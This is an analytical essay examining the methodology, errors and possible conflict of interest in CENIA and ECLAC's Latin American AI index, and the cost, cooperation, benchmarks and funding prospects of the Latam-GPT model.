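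Another problem with the formula is that a country's score depends on the best and worst performers as well as on its own performance. If the leader doubles its computing capacity, the other countries' computing scores can fall even if their own capacity stays the same.

The team also found mistakes in its 2024 spreadsheets. It had left conference papers out of the research score, counted research again under innovation, and divided Colombia's unicorns by Chile's population because cells had shifted. To its credit, it published the old and new totals side by side. But the table of corrected unicorn scores also looks wrong, though this may only be a printing error. It gives Brazil 39.27 instead of about 80, and it gives Cuba 39.27 and Uruguay 52.84 although neither had any unicorns.

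The 2026 edition calls for similar caution because, according to TeleSemana, it added the affordability of paid AI tools and broadened the measurement of computing capacity and professional skills. Newspapers still compare the years. For example, Salazar Gaitán (2026), in La República's *Colombia se mantiene cuarta en adopción de inteligencia artificial en la región*, reported that Colombia had gained a point. Uruguay's rise of almost five points is notable, but it could reflect real progress, the new measures or both. The order of the top three is safer evidence, and it has not changed since 2024.

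### Is the gap with richer regions widening?

The 2025 scores don't measure how Latin American and Caribbean countries compare with countries outside the region, because the formula compares them only with one another. The region's best country on a sub-indicator gets 100, even if it is far behind Singapore. The 2026 edition includes Singapore, Germany, Spain, Estonia and Portugal for comparison, which should eventually help.

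Soto's claim has better support elsewhere in the 2025 report. In their foreword, he and Durán say that the region's gap with the world average in AI talent has widened since 2022. They also say that the region receives 1.12% of global AI investment but produces 6.6% of global GDP, a roughly sixfold shortfall. In ECLAC's foreword to the same report, its executive secretary cites a study that found a fourfold shortfall. Either investment gap is serious, but only the talent finding shows a gap growing over time.

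### Plans without money

Soto's complaint about unfunded strategies appears well founded. According to TeleSemana, 85% of the countries had a national AI strategy in 2026, but only Brazil and Colombia had a budget for theirs. El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) also lists only those two. Colombia's budget is about US$116 million. Chile leads the ranking but has no budget for its strategy.

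The 85% figure is harder to accept as a sign of progress. It means that seventeen of twenty countries have a strategy, whereas Soto and colleagues counted nine of nineteen in the 2025 edition, with three more drafting one. Even if all three finished and Trinidad and Tobago joined the index with a strategy, the total would be only thirteen. Several governments may have moved very quickly, or the 2026 team may have counted more kinds of document as a strategy.

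The governance score does little to separate funded plans from unfunded ones. Under the 2025 rules, a strategy earns points for:

- its date, with full marks for 2024 or 2025
- the rank of the body that wrote it, with full marks for the presidency
- an update, or a planned update with a date
- any attention to gender and to sustainability
- a budget, with half marks for mentioning one and full marks for stating the amount
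- a mention of an implementation plan

A government can earn all these points before it spends anything. The strategy indicator is worth 6.25 of the index's 100 points, and the budget is one of its at least seven sub-indicators. The lack of funding that troubles Soto can therefore lower a country's score by less than one point.

Uruguay's strategy has no specified budget, but the country came second in the region on the strategy indicator, with a score of 89.81. It came third for governance overall despite scoring zero for AI regulation.

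Other parts of the governance score come a little closer to measuring enforcement. In data protection, for instance, the team checks whether a country has an authority to supervise the law. But an authority can exist without investigating anyone, so ILIA's governance score mostly measures documents and institutions. CENIA and ECLAC more or less concede this. They title one of their main findings for 2025 "Many plans, little action" and warn that strategies without implementation plans may remain aspirations.

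### CENIA ranks its own country first

Chile has come first in all four editions, as Corvalán (2026) notes in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*. CENIA, a Chilean centre that depends on Chilean public money, has an obvious interest in that result. It is also part of what it measures. ILIA counts AI research centres, researchers and publications, so CENIA's own work presumably raises Chile's research score.

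Chile's first place in the 2025 index depends more on what the index measures than on how it weights its three dimensions. Chile came first in enabling factors and in research, development and adoption, and second in governance, so only a heavier weight on governance could have moved it out of first place. Dividing by population helps a small country with strong universities, as the unicorn example shows, and an index of total capacity would probably put Brazil first.

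Correcting the 2024 errors also favoured Chile. Its research score rose while every other country's fell, and its lead over Brazil grew from 3.8 points to 5.9. Chile does well at the conferences that the team had left out by mistake, so the change is not evidence of bias, but it does show how much the result can depend on a technical decision made in Santiago.

The index has some safeguards. The weights and much of the method are public, ECLAC shares the work, and an advisory committee of seventy people from eighteen countries had ten days to comment on the draft in August 2025. The team also openly reports Chile's weaknesses, including thirteenth place for software development and tenth for international engagement. The latter is somewhat at odds with Chile's role as the home of a campaign for regional cooperation.

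Neither CENIA nor ECLAC appears to have answered the conflict-of-interest question directly. Antonia Moreno, CENIA's head of public advocacy and ILIA's executive secretary, came closest to a reply when she said in Cooperativa's *Vanguardia chilena en IA bajo examen* (2026) that Chile is doing well in the index but still has a lot to do. That is a warning against complacency and does not address who does the ranking. A fairly cheap outside audit of the calculations would be a better answer.

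### What the index says about cooperation, and who uses it

According to Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* (2026), the 2026 edition concludes that the region's future in AI depends on collaboration in data, talent and compute, which repeats Soto's thesis. But ILIA mostly scores countries one at a time. Its international dimension covers participation in standards work and in international organisations, and the 2025 weighting assigns nothing to shared data or jointly owned computers. The index can show that capacities are uneven, which is a reason to consider cooperation, but not yet whether countries that cooperate do better.

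Soto told RedCLARA that governments use ILIA to develop public policies and inform their AI strategies, but he gave no example. ECLAC's *ILIA 2025* describes the index as a "policy-design instrument". There seems to be no public record of a national government changing a particular law, budget or programme because of its ILIA score.

The clearest official use of the index is the collective eLAC2026 target of six "pioneers", meaning countries with more than 60 points. The 2026 edition still has only three. Colombia, Costa Rica and Argentina came closest to joining them, with 56.8, 56 and 55.6 points. The target was questionable in any case, because a country can pass 60 points when CENIA changes the method, or stay below because its neighbours have improved faster.

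## Latam-GPT and the case for shared computing

Soto presents Latam-GPT as proof that cooperation can work. He told RedCLARA in an interview that the project includes a shared computing network, and that countries working together could develop regional infrastructure able to support large models. CENIA and its partners have since released the model, so readers can check what kind of cooperation it needed.

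Soto gave two more reasons for the project in an interview with WIRED, which Rivero (2026) quotes in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*. He thinks the leading models mostly serve other parts of the world, so a Latin American school that asked one for an example would probably get George Washington. He also said the region's academics rarely get to work closely with such models, and compared this to studying magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner.

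### How the team built the model

Latam-GPT is an adapted version of Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in 2024. According to the team's model card, a technical description, it has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. A copy of the card is on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) gives an outdated figure of about 50 billion.

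The team trained the model further in two stages. They first trained it to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, in a collection of about 297 billion tokens covering twenty countries. They then trained it on examples of instructions and good answers.

Omar Florez, who led the first stage of Latam-GPT, explains in a 2026 slide presentation that Latin American names, places and dialect words are so rare in web text that a model has little chance to learn them (Florez, *Latam GPT*). So the team gathered material from universities, national libraries and congresses, much of it never before collected from the web, and also generated some text artificially.

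Training a model on new material can make it worse at tasks it could already do. Florez reports that accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 73% to 63%. The team tried smaller adjustments at each step and mixed science and technology material back in. The model card has no test scores, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy the released version recovered.

Counts of the partner institutions vary. Rivero reports 33 institutional alliances, the model card lists more than 75 institutions, and TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) gives about 60 from fifteen countries. These counts may cover different things, but by any of them the data collection was a regional effort.

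### What the training cost

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. The rest of this estimate for the first stage depends on assumed chip speeds and rental prices.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6 × 70 billion × 300 billion | 1.26 × 10²³ |
| Useful speed of one chip | 40% of the roughly 990 trillion operations a second that an Nvidia H200 can do at most | about 400 trillion a second |
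| Chip-hours | Operations divided by speed | about 88,000 |
| Duration | 128 chips | about 29 days |
| Cost | $2 to $4 per chip-hour | about $180,000 to $350,000 |

Florez gives the same number of operations and a believable cost of $360,000, just above this range. But he also says that 128 chips would need only six days, which isn't believable because each chip would have to run at almost twice its maximum speed in the 16-bit arithmetic normally used for training.

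Rivero reports initial funding of about $550,000, with $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF. If Florez's figure is right, one training run would have used about two-thirds of that. The remaining $190,000 could hardly have paid for all the staff, data collection, failed experiments and testing, so the partners probably contributed a lot of unpaid work. The $550,000 also seems to exclude the $10 million that the University of Tarapacá, in northern Chile, invested in a supercomputing centre.

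These numbers do not support Soto's claim that no single country could provide the computing capacity, at least for this model. Many governments in the region could rent 128 chips for a month. On the same assumptions, even repeating Meta's training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama on about 15 trillion tokens would cost roughly $9 million to $18 million in chip time. His claim is more plausible for the much larger models that leading companies now build, and for countries with very small research budgets.

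Latam-GPT needed cooperation more for its data than for its computing power. A Chilean centre could have bought the chips alone, but it would have needed local partners to gain access to the libraries and archives of twenty countries.

### Would pooling the region's computers help?

The 2026 edition of ILIA found that Brazil has 87.7% of the graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used to train AI) that the study identified in the region, and 92% of its processing capacity, according to Canal-AR. If the region's countries shared all their machines, Brazil would gain access to only 14% more GPUs and 9% more processing capacity. The other countries together would have access to about eight times as many GPUs as they have now. Mexico, which has around 2% of the GPUs, would have access to about 50 times as many.

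Brazil cannot use its machines while other countries are using them. If the countries divided computing time by population, Brazil would get roughly a third of it, far less than it has now, so it would want something in return, such as payment or access to data. It could also share its machines only when they would otherwise be idle, and so give up little.

Pooling existing machines would also not reduce the region's overall shortage of chips. The index's five comparison countries, which include Germany, average 244.7 GPUs per million people, compared with 8.5 in Latin America, according to El Economista's *América Latina quiere desarrollar IA propia* (2026). The widely reported 29-fold gap is the ratio of these two per-person figures, although TeleSemana presented it as a comparison between Germany and Brazil.

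Shared computing also has technical limits. According to Florez, chips in the same server exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second, and servers in the same cluster at 50 to 100. Connections between countries are usually much slower, so machines in São Paulo and Santiago could not easily train one large model together. A shared network would more realistically let a researcher in Asunción book time on a machine in São Paulo. In 2023, ministers called this general kind of sharing "advisable", and their later roadmaps provide for studies of it.

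The case for buying new machines together is stronger. Several small countries could together afford a cluster large enough for serious work, and keep it busy more of the time than any could alone. ILIA's *enabling factors 2025* (2025) had already suggested regional technology consortia to even out access. At the launch of the 2026 index, Juan Moscoso, a regional sales manager at the chip maker AMD, proposed a system to give every country access, for which AMD would presumably hope to sell some of the chips.

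Raúl Katz, a telecommunications expert formerly at Columbia University, was less worried about capacity. According to TeleSemana, he said at the same event that the region has enough infrastructure to run the AI services it is likely to need around the end of the decade. He and Soto could both be right, because running a trained model takes far less capacity than training one.

Soto described the shared network in 2025, but there is little public evidence that Latam-GPT uses machines in several countries. Rivero writes that the project set up computing infrastructure for AI research in multiple countries, but he names only one site, Tarapacá. The model runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

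### What CENIA has released, and who uses it

President Gabriel Boric launched Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026, but programmers could not download it until 29 May, the publication date given in its model card, Featherless' *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026). The project's Hugging Face page, *LatamGPT*, also offers a small model for filtering training data. In the model card, the team promised to publish the training data, a catalogue of its sources and a technical report "soon", but none of these seems to have appeared by December 2026.

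The released model is open in the sense that anyone who accepts Meta's Llama licence can download and adapt it, including for commercial use. Running it is harder because the parameters alone need about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory. The team therefore recommends several high-end GPUs, and most schools or small municipalities would have to use somebody else's computers.

It is not yet clear whether Latam-GPT answers questions about the region better than other models do. The team made two tests of its own. Choclo has 200,000 questions and answers based on the Wikidata database, and Trueque has 2,000 collected from Latin American users of a live chat. These tests are useful for development but do not replace an outside evaluation.

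LatamQA, a test of more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions based on Wikipedia articles, is the best prospect for an outside comparison. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) leaves Latam-GPT's row blank pending the model's official release, and no score seems to have been published since. The comparison would not be fully independent, because two of the researchers hold posts at CENIA.

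| Model | Questions on Spanish-speaking Latin America, in Spanish | Questions on Spain, in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 81.5% | 88.0% |
| PatagonIA | 82.0% | 86.9% |
| Mistral-medium | 83.9% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-large | 85.4% | 87.6% |

Every model did better on the questions about Spain. This gives some support to Soto's complaint about foreign models, although those questions may have been easier. The gap is only about two points for Mistral-large, a general-purpose French model, so companies may close much of it just by building better models. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. PatagonIA, a rival model specialised in Chilean Spanish, scored below Mistral-medium. Karmim and colleagues write that it did not beat GPT-4.1-mini either, but in their own figures PatagonIA scored slightly higher.

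There is little evidence that Latam-GPT is being used. In November 2025, Brookings reported that several Chilean municipalities were testing it to reduce school dropout and improve health services, but no results seem to be public. The project's Hugging Face page showed 891 downloads of the model some weeks after its release. TeleSemana wrote in October 2026 that the model was not yet a finished application for companies or users.

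### Can it compete, and does it need to?

Rivero doubts that Latam-GPT can keep any lead it achieves on regional subjects. Large companies can adapt their own products to Latin America at little extra cost, and their budgets are thousands of times bigger.

The team usually replies that it isn't trying to compete. A team member told The World (*An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America*, 2025) that the aim was to build a tool "from and for Latin America". Not competing is reasonable for a research project, but a ministry choosing a model for its schools will still compare Latam-GPT with the alternatives, and it has little reason to pick Latam-GPT unless the model is better, cheaper or easier to control for some purpose.

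Soto's comparison with a scanner is a stronger reply, because a research tool can be useful without being the best of its kind. Researchers mainly gained experience of assembling data and training a model at this scale, since they could already download and study Llama. Rivero also sees such skills as the project's main value. He thinks the project should be judged against the alternative of a region that only consumes AI made elsewhere.

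### Dependence on American companies

Latam-GPT is also meant to make the region more independent, but it relies heavily on American technology. By the rule of thumb above, Meta used about fifty times as many operations to train the original model as the team used to adapt it. Brookings points out that an adapted model inherits the original's way of splitting up words and its cultural biases.

In October 2026, CENIA and Microsoft announced a two-year agreement that begins with $250,000 in Azure credits, valid until February 2027. The credits are worth as much as CAF's contribution. At $4 per chip-hour, they would buy about 62,500 chip-hours, fewer than the training run needed.

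Training a model from scratch would reduce the dependence on Meta. Florez estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens would cost $1.2 million, while the assumptions used above give a range of $1.2 million to $2.4 million. The resulting model would probably be weaker than Llama, which was trained on more than seven times as much text. Starting with Llama was sensible given the project's budget.

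The team also has more control than a customer of a closed service, because it can keep its copy of the model and move it to another company's machines or to Tarapacá's, though it would still need someone to pay for the machines.

### Languages and permission to use texts

Latam-GPT officially supports Spanish, Portuguese and English but no indigenous language, so the current version offers Quechua speakers little that foreign models do not. Brookings wrote before the launch that the training text included indigenous languages. That may be true of some documents, but the model card lists indigenous peoples only as a subject. CENIA plans to add their languages gradually, according to Chile's promotion agency, Marca Chile (2026). CENIA's general manager told Brookings that representing the region's full diversity would probably take at least a decade.

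Copyright is a problem for the next version too. Countries in the region lack specific rules on text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of text), and the 2026 index describes this gap as an obstacle to training models locally. CENIA relied on agreements with institutions, which reduce the legal risk but limit how much text it can use.

A legal exception for research would give developers more text without the cost of new machines. It would also let them use work without permission, whereas the Latam-GPT team told The World that it had explicit permission for all its data. That claim is hard to check without the promised catalogue, and Florez's slides mention high-quality web data as well as material from partners.

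### Who will keep paying?

Brookings considers sustained investment the project's main challenge, since a model needs constant updating and the region's best researchers often leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Rivero recalls that in 2009 UNASUR, a union of South American states, announced a fibre-optic network to make the region less dependent on internet routes through the United States. Governments never built it, partly because of political disagreements and a lack of money.

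Latam-GPT is further along than that network and much cheaper. A development bank, a research centre and a few universities could keep it going through a change of government. But there seems to be no public commitment to fund it beyond the Microsoft agreement, and the credits expire in February 2027.

Florez places Latam-GPT among open regional models, including Southeast Asia's SEA-LION and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's Salamandra. Brookings attributes the success of projects like SEA-LION to centralised governance and ample resources. CENIA's coordination gives Latam-GPT some centralised governance, but the project has very limited resources.

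Chile's government changed a month after the launch. The new science minister, Ximena Lincolao, spoke at the presentation of the 2026 index in October. According to TeleSemana, she acknowledged the country's work on AI and said the government was considering how Chile could enter other parts of the industry, such as semiconductors, given its minerals and mining tradition. She does not appear to have said publicly whether the government will fund Latam-GPT.
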